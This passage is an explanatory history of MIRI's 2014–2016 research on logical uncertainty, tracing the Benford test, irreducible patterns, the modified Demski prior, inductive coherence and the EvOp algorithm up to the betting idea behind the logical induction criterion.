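# How MIRI's work on asymptotic logical uncertainty became the logical induction criterion in 2016

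## What problem was MIRI working on, and what was the Benford test?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that the reasoner could settle by computation or proof but has not yet settled. For example, nobody has the computing power to check whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, and a sensible person gives that claim a probability of about 1/10. Yet the digit isn't random, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, and the claim is already true or false. Mathematicians often make such judgments. Before trying any divisors, they might put the chance that a very large number N is prime at about 1/ln N, and they have views on how likely famous conjectures are to be true.

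The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, studied logical uncertainty as part of its work on making advanced AI reliable. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gave the example of a reasoner who has the full code of a program and understands the language, but cannot say what result the code will produce. People are in this position to some degree whenever they reason about practical matters. In January 2015 MIRI thought nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Over the next twenty months Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with several colleagues on partial theories. This work led to the logical induction criterion, which they published in September 2016.

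### Why coherent probabilities do not help

Probability theory is the obvious tool for handling uncertainty, but its axioms give every logical truth probability 1. Anyone whose beliefs obey the axioms must therefore already be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Dogramaci (2018) discusses this difficulty, which is usually called the problem of logical omniscience.

For sentences in a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, the property at issue is coherence. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, define an assignment P of probabilities to sentences as coherent if it meets three conditions:

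- P(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ.
- P(φ) = 0 for every φ that contradicts the theory.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

The first condition rules out uncertainty about the result of any calculation that finishes. If a program halts and prints 7, a step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof that it prints 7. So "this program prints 7" is a theorem, and a coherent P gives it probability 1. The same goes for every digit of π. A coherent P can still give probabilities between 0 and 1 to undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. No algorithm can compute a coherent P, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as the state of knowledge of a reasoner who has thought forever.

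A weaker requirement, limit coherence, lets an algorithm revise its probabilities indefinitely, as long as each sentence's probability converges and the limits are coherent. Algorithms can achieve this, but it doesn't constrain what they believe at any particular time. An algorithm could give probability 0.99 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, keep that number for a billion years, drop it to 0 on finishing the calculation, and still be limit coherent. Requiring certainty, at stage n, about every theorem with a proof of length n or less doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm could still assign an arbitrary probability until the proof turns up, which is the only period when the probability is needed.

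Limit coherence leaves out an ordinary kind of reasoning. Suppose a question belongs to a class in which the answer has been "yes" 25% of the time. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observe that a quick estimate of the probability of "yes" should be close to 0.25, and that a theory concerned only with final limits ignores this, because the probability for each decidable question ends up at 0 or 1.

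The best-known limit-coherent construction in MIRI's circle was the Demski prior. Demski (2012) set out its original form in *Logical Prior Probability*. A random process draws sentences one at a time and discards any that contradicts the sentences already kept, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. Garrabrant describes a later version in a post on modifying the Demski prior, part of the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. This version draws random programs instead and keeps a program's claims if they are consistent with everything kept so far.

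### From late digits of π to first digits of huge numbers

Garrabrant began working on the problem without knowing that Abram Demski had already worked on it. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, 2018) dates the start to June 2013, with a post on the community blog Less Wrong about how to merge different probabilities for the same event. The motivation was that an agent might assign separate probabilities to two facts and then discover that they are logically equivalent. Garrabrant's first proposal was to repeatedly find a set of sentences whose probabilities should sum to one but do not, and shift the probabilities to correct the sum. Garrabrant conjectured that this process would converge to the coherent distribution that does best in the worst case, when an adversary chooses which sentences are true.

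In December 2013 Garrabrant described the proposal to Demski, whom he took to be just a smart person at his local Less Wrong meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own. They spent some months trying to prove the conjecture, and in April 2014 they started the first MIRIx, a local workshop on MIRI's research problems, largely for this purpose. They dropped the proposal after noticing that observing a new logical fact could drastically lower a sentence's probability when it plainly should not. Garrabrant later reposted the idea for its interesting properties, but *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, the repost, ranks it below even the original Demski prior.

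The two of them visited MIRI in August 2014 to talk about logical uncertainty, and the conversation turned to the probability that a sufficiently late digit of π is 0. In the limit the answer is 0 or 1, but they wanted to know what probability to assign long before that, and neither the abandoned proposal nor the Demski prior gave a useful answer. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project, which he called the Benford test, to the Los Angeles group.

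Any machine that searches through all proofs will eventually give the right answer to any one decidable question, so testing it on a single question reveals little. In the opening post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) therefore based the project on a different test, in which the machine gets harder and harder questions as it gets more time to think, and is judged on whether its answers converge along the whole sequence. For example, it might be asked about digits of π whose positions grow far faster than its thinking time. The probability it assigns to each digit being a 5 should approach 1/10.

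The Benford test uses first digits in place of late ones. Benford's law states that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers the leading digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). That makes 1 the leading digit about 30% of the time and 9 only about 5%. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. Now define a fast-growing function by three rules:

- 3 ↑^1 k = 3^k
- 3 ↑^n 1 = 3
- 3 ↑^n k = 3 ↑^(n−1) (3 ↑^n (k−1))

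The number 3 ↑^1 3 is 27, and 3 ↑^2 3 is 3^27, a little over 7.6 trillion. The number 3 ↑^3 3 is a tower of exponents containing more than 7.6 trillion threes, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. But it is a power of 3, so the reasonable quick estimate of the chance that it begins with a 1 is log10(2), or about 0.30103.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turn this into an exact requirement. List all the sentences of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as φ_1, φ_2 and so on, and let s_n be the position in the list of the sentence "the first digit of 3 ↑^n 3 is a 1". Fix a time allowance T(N) that increases with N and lies between N and 3 ↑^k N for some fixed k. A machine M takes a number N and outputs a probability M(N) for the sentence φ_N, in time at most proportional to T(N) · N^4 · log T(N). It passes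 the Benford test if

M(s_n) → log10(2) as n → ∞.

The factor N^4 · log T(N) is there because the algorithm in the paper needs that much extra time. Because k stays fixed while n grows, the allowance cannot grow as fast as 3 ↑^n 3.

An earlier formulation of the test, in the second post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used a different family of enormous numbers, the Ackermann numbers. Some of these are powers of 10, which always begin with a 1. Garrabrant switched to 3 ↑^n 3 to avoid these exceptions.

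### What counts as passing honestly

A program that prints 0.30103 for every question would pass the test without learning anything about first digits. The point of the test was to find a method that arrives at 0.30103 for the same reason a person would, and that would give a different number for a different sequence.

The probability log10(2), about 0.3, is right partly because about 30% of the sentences are true, but that frequency is not enough on its own. If the sentences with even n were true 50% of the time and those with odd n only 10% of the time, the overall frequency would still be 30%, but 0.3 would be a poor answer for every sentence. Log10(2) is right only if no quick method can find a subsequence on which another probability does better, so the sequence has to look like flips of a biased coin to any fast enough method.

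The 2015 paper captures this with the notion of an irreducible pattern. Let S be an infinite set of positions in the list of sentences such that every φ_N with N in S is provable or disprovable, and such that some program can recognise the members of S within time T(N). Now let W be any other program, k(W) bits long, and use it to pick out a subset of S, again within time T(N). Look at the first m members that W picks, and let r(m, W) be the fraction of them that are provable. Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a single constant c such that, for every W and every m of at least 3 for which W picks that many members,

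|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

No short program can select members of S that are true noticeably more or less often than p. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so any lasting discrepancy eventually breaks the bound. In the example with odd and even n, a short program could select the even cases, which are true with frequency 0.5, and the fixed gap of 0.2 from p would eventually exceed the bound.

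The shape of the bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running average of a sequence of coin flips strays from its expected value. These deviations are of order √(log log m) / √m, so real coin flips would fail a tighter bound. Garrabrant notes in his post on irreducible patterns that the definition is tight in this sense. The factor k(W) gives longer programs more slack, because there are exponentially many of them and some will inevitably pick out lucky streaks. The paper proves that, with this allowance, a sequence of real coin flips satisfies the bound for all programs at once with probability 1.

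The generalized Benford test then requires that M(N) converge to p along every irreducible pattern with probability p, for every p, so a constant answer no longer works. Passing it guarantees passing the original test only if the sentences about 3 ↑^n 3 are an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2), which the paper conjectures but does not prove. This matters little because, as the 2016 conference version notes, any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys Benford's law would serve as the example.

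### An attempt that failed

The group worked on the test for about six months without success. One failed attempt, an approach inspired by Solomonoff induction, surprised them enough that Garrabrant (2015) wrote it up on 22 June on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), where MIRI researchers and others posted intermediate results.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that combines the predictions of all programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Garrabrant's version added time limits. It drew programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, until one reproduced all the answers already known, then used that program to guess a much later answer. The programs could also use randomness.

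There was a decent argument that this would work. If a program does well in general but gives the wrong probability on the Benford sentences, it can be patched to answer "true" with probability log10(2) on those sentences and leave its other answers unchanged. The patch adds a fixed number of bits, while the gain in accuracy accumulates without limit, so the patched program should eventually beat the original.

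The argument leaves out an effect of the selection. A program survives only if it gets all the answers right, which favours programs that tie a later answer to an earlier guess. A month later, Garrabrant gave a clean example in a post on the concrete failure. Let f(n) be a bit that takes about 2^n steps to compute, and that faster methods can predict no better than the flip of a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. Let E be a sequence whose entry at each even position n is f(n). At each odd position 2k+1, the entry is 1 if f(2k+1) and f(10^k) differ, and 0 if they agree.

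A predictor reaching position 2k+1 can compute neither bit, so it should output 1 with probability 2 · (1/3) · (2/3) = 4/9. When it reaches position 10^k, much later, it has time to compute f(2k+1) but still not f(10^k), and the right probability there is 1/3. If f(2k+1) is 0, the entries at 2k+1 and 10^k must be equal, so a program that gives different answers at the two positions is certain to be wrong at one of them. The surviving programs are the ones that copy their earlier answer, or reverse it when f(2k+1) is 1. The prediction at 10^k therefore flips between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles at 1/3, because it is determined by an earlier guess that carries no information about f(10^k).

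In the comments, Demski questioned whether Garrabrant's original, more complicated example worked as stated, and Garrabrant supplied a repaired version. Garrabrant also said he had no proof that the method fails on the full list of ZFC sentences, only on artificially restricted lists. Still, he suspected that no method can pass the Benford test if it scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them by score and simplicity. If he was right, the familiar approach to universal prediction was the wrong place to start.

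### The algorithm of 2015

In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the Benford test. He later described it as "really hacky and ugly". To judge a sentence, the algorithm searches for a suitable comparison class, meaning a simple class of sentences that includes the one being judged, and looks at how often members of that class have been true. It then checks that no subclass containing the sentence has a clearly different frequency.

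Given N, the algorithm considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also considers all programs shorter than log N bits that accept N within time T(N), and it uses these programs in two roles. A program X proposes a comparison class, namely the sentences X accepts. A program Y objects, by picking out a part of that class where the frequency may be different. For each pair, the algorithm goes through the earlier sentences that both X and Y accept, in order, for as long as it can settle each one by proof or disproof within time T(N). Call the number of settled sentences Q and the fraction of them that are true F. With K(X) and K(Y) for the lengths of the programs in bits, the score of a candidate P is

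B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

A low score is good. The first term penalises complicated comparison classes. The second measures how far P lies from the observed frequency, in units of the fluctuation a coin would show, discounted when the program Y is long. For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. It then takes the highest of these scores over all Y, which represents the strongest objection to P, and outputs the P that makes this number smallest. That is, it minimises over P the maximum over Y of the minimum over X of B(X, Y, P).

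Suppose that φ_N is one of the Benford sentences, the candidate is P = 0.5, and X is a program that accepts every sentence. A program Y that accepts only the Benford sentences counts against this candidate, even if about half of all settled sentences are true and X therefore seems to support it. About 30% of the sentences that X and Y both accept are true, so P misses by 0.2. If Y is 10 bits long, the second term is about 1.3 when Q is ten thousand and about 12 when Q is a million, and it keeps growing. No other choice of X helps for long, because its overlap with Y still consists of Benford sentences, and in an irreducible pattern the share of true sentences in every simple selection is close to 0.3.

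The proof that the algorithm passes the generalized test is similar. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it.

1. Use Z as the comparison class, with P as close to p as the grid of candidates allows. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, no objecting program Y can push the score above a certain constant C, however large N becomes. So the winning candidate also scores below C.
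2. Use Z as the objecting program, with a P that differs from p by at least some fixed ε. Any X longer than C bits already scores at least C through the first term. Only finitely many shorter programs remain, and for each of them the second term eventually passes C as Q grows.

For large enough N, every candidate that differs from p by ε or more loses to one close to p. This holds for any ε > 0, so the output converges to p.

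The running time is at most proportional to T(N) · N^4 · log T(N). There are about N candidates, at most N programs in each of the two roles, and at most N earlier sentences to check, which gives N^4 rounds of simulation, each taking about T(N) · log T(N) steps. Garrabrant and colleagues say that this running time is not practically useful. The theorem also doesn't specify how large N must be before the answers are good. For the Benford sentences N would have to be enormous, because the algorithm learns only from cases it has already settled, and settling even the first few means finding the leading digits of numbers like 3 ↑^3 3. The result does show that a computable method can learn the right frequency on every irreducible pattern without having any of the frequencies built in.

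### What the paper left open

The 2015 algorithm gives each sentence one probability and never revises it, so checking whether it converges on a single sentence ψ requires a sequence of equivalent sentences, made by repeatedly adding double negations to ψ. Each is further down the list than the last, and the algorithm has more time for later sentences. If ψ is provable, the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1 and the algorithm's answers converge to 1, while if ψ is disprovable, they converge to 0.

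The proof does not apply to an undecidable ψ, because irreducible patterns contain only decidable sentences. The paper left open whether the algorithm's probabilities for ψ converge and, if they do, whether the limits are coherent. The Demski prior, by contrast, had coherent limits for every sentence but no guarantee about frequencies along the way. The paper closes by asking whether some machine both passes the generalized Benford test and converges on every sentence (Question 6.3). Question 6.5 adds the condition that the limits be coherent.

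Garrabrant's post on random logical extensions explains why one cannot use the 2015 algorithm for the decidable sentences and the Demski prior for the rest. The two demands never conflict, since passing the test depends only on decidable sentences and the remaining limits depend only on undecidable ones. But no algorithm can sort the sentences into the two groups, so a single method has to meet both demands even though it cannot always determine which one applies to a given sentence.

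## Why did respecting logic and learning frequencies need two different algorithms?

By the summer of 2015 Garrabrant had one algorithm that learned frequencies and another whose probabilities had coherent limits, and he wanted a single method that did both. Over the following months he and his colleagues improved both approaches a great deal but did not combine them. On 21 April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced the results as solutions to two separate problems.

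One problem is to notice logical relations between claims before proving them. For example, a good reasoner should see that "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" exclude each other, and give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, without running the program. The other problem is to notice how often similar claims have been true, as a person does with unknown digits of π. In its April post, MIRI reported that the methods for one problem did not appear to help with the other, and left open whether a single algorithm could solve both. Garrabrant had already found the idea that joins them, in February.

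### Inductive coherence

Limit coherence applies to each sentence separately and allows the algorithm unlimited time on it. In July 2015, at MIRI's first summer fellows programme, Garrabrant defined a stronger property, in which the algorithm faces a new sentence at every stage of its computation. This property was originally called "uniform coherence" but was later renamed "inductive coherence", and the paper on it was retitled to match.

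Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider an algorithm M that gives, at each stage n, a probability M_n(φ) to any sentence φ. They call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if some program prints the sentences in order and reaches the nth within a time polynomial in n. Write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

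1. M_n(⊥) → 0.
2. M_n(φ_n) converges for every quickly computable sequence in which, provably, each sentence implies the next.
3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) → 1 for any three quickly computable sequences such that, provably for every n, exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

M has to get the nth sentence roughly right by stage n. The lengths of the proofs may grow much faster than n, in which case M has to learn the pattern without them. The definition does not limit M's computation time at each stage, which may be exponential in n or worse.

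It follows that if a program can quickly list theorems, M's probabilities for them tend to 1, however long their proofs are. To see this, let φ_n be the nth theorem on the list and apply condition 3 to the sequences φ_n, ⊥ and ⊥. Exactly one of the three is true, because φ_n is a theorem and ⊥ is false, so M_n(φ_n) + 2M_n(⊥) → 1. The second term tends to 0 by condition 1, so M_n(φ_n) → 1.

If φ_n and ψ_n are provably equivalent for every n, then exactly one of φ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥ is true, and so is exactly one of ψ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥. Subtracting one sum of probabilities from the other shows that the gap between M_n(φ_n) and M_n(ψ_n) tends to zero. A program can print the same sentence forever, so the conditions also apply to constant sequences, and inductive coherence therefore implies limit coherence.

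Garrabrant posted a first definition on IAFF on 14 August 2015 and soon replaced it. The first version made the time available for a sentence depend on its number in a fixed list, and covered only sequences that a program could compute quickly. The replacement, *Uniform Coherence 2*, paired each moment t with whatever sentence a program had most recently finished printing. A slow program leaves each sentence in place for longer, so, as Garrabrant noted, patterns that take longer to express also get more time to be recognized. Garrabrant asked in the post whether any algorithm met the new definition. The published paper went back to quickly computable sequences but kept the three conditions.

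### How the modified Demski prior meets the conditions

Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had already developed a suitable algorithm in 2014, the version of the Demski prior that draws random programs. It treats each program's output as a list of sentences and keeps or discards the whole list. In *The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent*, Garrabrant gave a proof that this modified version meets all three conditions, and credited the proof mainly to Fallenstein.

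No computer can check full consistency, so the algorithm approximates the check. At stage n it starts with a collection containing the first n axioms, draws 2^n random programs and runs each for 2^n steps. It goes through the resulting lists in order and adds each one that leaves the collection "consistent enough". M_n(φ) is the probability, over the random draws, that φ ends up in the collection.

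The check for "consistent enough" rejects a collection of sentences if it finds a contradiction with a proof of length at most 2^n. It also rejects a collection if, for some sentence φ of length at most 2^n, it would reject both the collection with φ added and the collection with "not φ" added. The second rule is needed because an inconsistent collection might have only very long proofs of contradiction, but short ones once either φ or "not φ" is added. Without that rule, the algorithm would then reject both sentences, and their probabilities would not sum to 1. With it, at least one of the two can always be added to an accepted collection.

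This gives M_n(φ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) → 1 for every quickly computable sequence. A program that prints only φ_n needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log2 n bits to specify n, so each draw produces such a program with probability at least c/n² for some constant c. With 2^n draws, the algorithm almost certainly tries both φ_n and "not φ_n" once n is large, and it keeps exactly one.

Suppose that a program Z lists theorems. With high probability, the algorithm draws Z after only a limited number of other programs. Some of those may contradict Z, but a list that contradicts a theorem is inconsistent with the axioms, and for large enough n the check will have ruled it out. The algorithm then accepts everything Z prints, including theorems whose proofs are far too long for it to find. Condition 3 follows because the sentences "exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true" form a quickly computable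 list of theorems, so the algorithm accepts them. For each of the three sentences, it also accepts either the sentence or its negation, so it must accept exactly one of the three.

The argument depends on drawing programs instead of sentences. The original Demski prior could draw the sentence "every sentence that Z prints is true", but it could also draw "some sentence that Z prints is false" first. This denial can be consistent, because the axioms may prove each sentence Z prints without proving the general claim that they are all true. Once drawn, the denial would permanently block the general claim. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is better than the original* points out that nothing can block the program Z in this way. An earlier list could exclude Z only by contradicting finitely many of the sentences Z prints, and no consistent list can do that because those sentences are theorems.

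None of this helps with the digits of π. For each n, consider the ten claims that the 10^n-th digit is a 0, a 1, and so on up to 9. Exactly one is true, and condition 3 extends to partitions of any fixed size, so an inductively coherent M must give the ten claims probabilities that sum to nearly 1. The conditions don't require these probabilities to be equal. Giving 0.91 to the 7 and 0.01 to each of the others would also satisfy the sum. The modified Demski prior doesn't correct this, because it tests programs only for consistency. The probability of a 7 depends on which surviving programs happen to output a claim about that digit first, and the algorithm never counts how often earlier digits were 7s. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect the right answer of 1/10.

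### Experts that may abstain

Learning frequencies requires tracking how accurate predictions have been, and Garrabrant's 2015 algorithm for the Benford test did this clumsily. In November 2015 he presented a much cleaner algorithm at a seminar in Berkeley. It used a pool of forecasters, known in machine learning as sleeping experts, each of which can decline to make a prediction on any given question.

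*Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes an algorithm of this kind. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities that many programs output, giving more weight to programs that have done well. When a program abstains, the algorithm scores the program as if it had given the algorithm's own probability, so the program's weight doesn't change. A program that is good only at predicting digits of π can therefore gain influence on those digits and abstain on everything else without losing weight.

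For every program that runs within the time limit there is a constant c > 0 such that, over the first n questions the program answers, for any n,

(product of the algorithm's probabilities for the correct answers) ≥ c · (the program's own product).

Suppose a program gives the correct answers probability 0.9 on some class of questions while the algorithm keeps giving them 0.5. The ratio of the algorithm's product to the program's would shrink by a factor of 1.8 with each question and eventually fall below any c, so the algorithm cannot stay at 0.5 for long. This property is enough to pass the generalized Benford test whenever the target frequency is rational. A commenter on the draft compared the algorithm to a prediction market in which programs bet on questions of their choice.

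However, the guarantee holds only in a narrow domain. The algorithm weights programs by how they did on previous questions, so it needs those answers soon enough to use them. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, a post that sorts prediction problems by difficulty, treats the easiest level as almost completely solved by this algorithm. At the next level, every answer still arrives eventually, but after much longer gaps, and the problem becomes surprisingly hard.

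### When one lucky streak outweighs the whole record

Long delays in feedback do harm when many questions share an answer. The IAFF post that introduced the Entangled Benford Test, *Second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback*, constructs a sequence in which the answer changes only when n reaches a new square number. Each answer is a bit that no fast program can predict better than a fair coin, so the right probability is always 1/2. But from j² until the next square, the same bit appears 2j + 1 times in a row. Suppose a program assigns probability 1/2 almost everywhere, but 2/3 on a few very long stretches spaced enormously far apart. Whenever the bit on one of these stretches turns out to be 1, the program gains more than it has ever lost. All the algorithms the MIRI researchers had considered by then failed on this sequence, including the one that passed the original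 Benford test.

The Entangled Benford Test is a logical version of this problem. At time 2^n, the algorithm must assign a probability to the sentence "the first digit of 3 ↑^⌊√n⌋ 3 is a 1", where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. These probabilities must converge to log10(2). The sentences are the same as in the original test, but each now comes up many times before its answer is available.

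The post also hints at a solution. The lucky program beats the constant 1/2 by larger and larger margins from time to time, but it keeps falling behind again, and no program pulls steadily away from the constant 1/2. However, a copy of the lucky program that outputs 1/2 on the special stretches too does pull steadily away from the original. A good scoring rule should pick out forecasters without such a rival.

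*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) frames the problem as online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes successive predictions and gets feedback as it goes. Most earlier work assumed that feedback comes immediately or after a bounded delay. But a reasoner that checks small computations and predicts much larger ones gets its feedback later and later, with no bound on the delay.

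The usual measure of success in online learning is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best forecaster in a given pool. A good learner's average regret per prediction should go to zero. The paper shows why this fails by having an environment flip a series of fair coins. Forecasters must predict the kth coin 10^(k−1) times before the environment reveals it. With squared error as the loss, a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 every time. A forecaster who always says heads with certainty pays 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. Suppose the first five coins land tails, tails, tails, heads, tails:

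| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Total loss, always 0.5 | Total loss, always heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | tails | 11 | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | tails | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The forecast of 0.5 is the best possible, since no one has any information about the next coin. Always predicting heads has twice the expected loss. Yet after the fourth coin lands heads, the heads forecaster's total loss is lower by 166.75, which is 15% of the largest loss possible by then, even though it was wrong about every earlier coin. Which forecaster has the lower total loss keeps changing forever, because each coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions up to that point.

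If the pool also contains a forecaster who always says tails, no learner can make its average regret go to zero. One of the two extreme forecasters does very well on each new coin, and to match it, a learner would have to lean towards the correct side every time. Giving later predictions less weight does not solve the problem in general. A weight proportional to 1/n would make the coins count about equally here, but it would fail if the environment repeated the kth coin 10^(10^k) times instead. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the same problem in real computations, such as when large physics simulations contain many copies of one chaotic subsystem.

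### EvOp

Garrabrant found a way around the problem in January 2016, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose. *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, an earlier forum post, had tried judging programs only on a very sparse set of questions, but its author soon found an error in it. The new algorithm, EvOp (short for "eventually optimal"), also uses sparse comparisons, and chooses them so that no forecaster can gain from repeating a single guess.

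EvOp compares two forecasters by finding a question on which both make predictions that differ by more than 1/m, for some whole number m. It then ignores everything else until the answer to that question arrives, before looking for the next disagreement. In the coin example, each coin now counts at most once. The heads forecaster does 0.25 better than the 0.5 forecaster on a coin that lands heads and 0.75 worse on one that lands tails, so it loses 0.25 per coin on average. After a hundred coins it will be about 25 behind, while chance typically shifts the total by only about 5.

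EvOp puts the forecasters in a list and gives the ith forecaster the score

max over j and m of [ i − j − m + Σ ( L_i − L_j − ρε/(2m²) ) ],

where the sum runs over the questions chosen for comparing forecasters i and j, and L_i and L_j are their losses on each question. Low scores are good. The constant ρ measures how strongly the loss function curves, and ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The last term gives the forecaster under judgment a small advantage on every question, so a rival that takes longer to prove itself has to prove more. EvOp copies the prediction of whichever available forecaster has the lowest score. As in the 2015 algorithm, the winner is the candidate whose strongest objection is weakest.

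The main theorem concerns any subsequence of questions s_1, s_2, … on which some forecaster f in the pool is optimal. This means that f's predictions minimise expected loss given the observations so far, and that the answers to all of them eventually arrive. Then the difference between EvOp's loss and f's loss on question s_n tends to 0 as n grows. The proof has two parts:

- With probability 1, the score of f stays below some bound forever, because in fair comparisons no rival can build up an unlimited lead over an optimal forecaster.
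- If another forecaster keeps differing from f by at least some fixed amount, its score goes to infinity.

Only finitely many forecasters can score below the bound, since the score includes the position i. Those that keep predicting on the subsequence must converge to f's predictions, so EvOp does too.

The theorem doesn't cover subsequences on which the pool has only good but imperfect forecasters, and Garrabrant and colleagues left open how to match the best of those. EvOp is also extremely slow. In the coin example, collecting twenty usable comparisons takes more than 10^19 predictions. The researchers give bounds on convergence time, but comment that to call them weak "is an understatement". The theorem also assumes a random environment, while the digits of π are fixed. Extending it to fixed sequences would require a definition of what it means for such a sequence to look random to every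 polynomial-time forecaster. They had no satisfactory definition, although they expected the result to hold.

### Why EvOp is not coherent

EvOp does not necessarily respect logic. It might copy one forecaster for the claim "this computation will halt and output 1" and a different forecaster for its negation, and nothing makes the two probabilities sum to 1. The paper notes this.

Undecidable sentences cause a deeper conflict. If EvOp is comparing two forecasters on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the comparison stops for good. The 2015 algorithm likewise went through past sentences in order and stopped at the first one it could not settle. Stopping avoids the bias that skipping unsettled sentences can introduce. If the true sentences in some class tend to have shorter proofs than the false ones have disproofs, the sentences settled so far will be mostly true, and an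 algorithm that skipped the rest would overestimate how often sentences in the class are true.

*Benford test with gaps*, another forum post, proposed a test that algorithms could not pass by stopping. The test mixes undecidable sentences into the pattern, so that to any fast program the sentences look provable with frequency p, disprovable with frequency q and undecidable the rest of the time. The algorithm's probabilities must approach the interval from p to 1 − q, which is 1/3 to 2/3 when p = q = 1/3.

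The post shows that no algorithm M can always converge to p/(p + q), the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences, which is 1/2 in this example. Suppose we rewrite the undecidable sentences so that the nth one becomes true if M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times. If M does this only finitely often, only finitely many sentences change and the target is still 1/2. But then M has to converge to 1/2, which would put it below 3/5 infinitely often, a contradiction. If M goes below 3/5 infinitely often, all the rewritten sentences are true and the target becomes 2/3, so M does not converge to the target.

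When the post appeared, every known algorithm that passed the Benford test relied on stopping at the first sentence that seemed undecidable, and the post's author suspected that this kept the algorithms from being coherent. A coherent reasoner must give each undecidable sentence a probability that fits with its probabilities for all the others, so it cannot stop when it reaches one.

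## What did Garrabrant see in February 2016, and what does the criterion say?

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that the Benford test and limit coherence are both special cases of one condition. Suppose a reasoner must accept bets at the probabilities it announces each day. A gambler with a finite amount of money sees those probabilities and can bet whenever they want. The condition is that no such gambler can win without limit.

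*History of the Development of Logical Induction* pairs each of the two tests with its own type of gambler. Suppose a reasoner keeps giving probability 0.2 to sentences in an irreducible pattern that are true 30% of the time. The reasoner fails the Benford test, and a gambler can get rich by betting on those sentences. If instead the probabilities of a sentence and its negation converge to values that sum to 0.9, the limits are incoherent, and a different gambler can get rich by betting on both.

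Garrabrant's sleeping experts algorithm of November 2015 already contained parts of this idea, since its forecasters could abstain. He had also noticed that hypotheses with access to the algorithm's overall probabilities could abstain by repeating them. This is much like a gambler looking at the prices and deciding not to bet.

Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. Jessica Taylor first pointed out that they could use continuity, as in earlier MIRI work on self-reference. That same day, she and Garrabrant showed how to construct probabilities that no gambler with a continuous strategy can win an unlimited amount against. They also checked that such gamblers are enough to enforce both the Benford test and a coherent limit. Garrabrant considers the core of logical induction finished at that point. The team spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, but the first algorithm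 they found already had basically all the properties in the final paper.

MIRI's April post, which described a single algorithm for both problems as still to be found, appeared about two months after the discovery. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced logical induction on 12 September, says that Garrabrant developed it while trying to find such an algorithm. Garrabrant's retrospective, written two years after the events, says that the team was unsure for much of the six months after February whether to make logical induction public, but it doesn't discuss the April post. He corrected the retrospective's date for the discovery to February 2016 after a reader's comment.

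In his slides on *Logical Induction*, Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, credits Garrabrant with the core idea and "many rapid subsequent insights". Critch had not expected anyone to solve the problem in this way for at least a decade.

### Where the betting idea came from

In the 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms of probability on the ground that people who violate them are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone gives probability 0.4 to rain tomorrow and 0.4 to no rain. A bookmaker can buy two tickets from them for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the seller loses 20 cents either way.

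*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) names these arguments as a key inspiration. It also repeats an objection that Ellery Eells raised in 1990. A bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. For example, someone who has computed a digit of π can win money for certain from someone who gives each possible digit probability 1/10.

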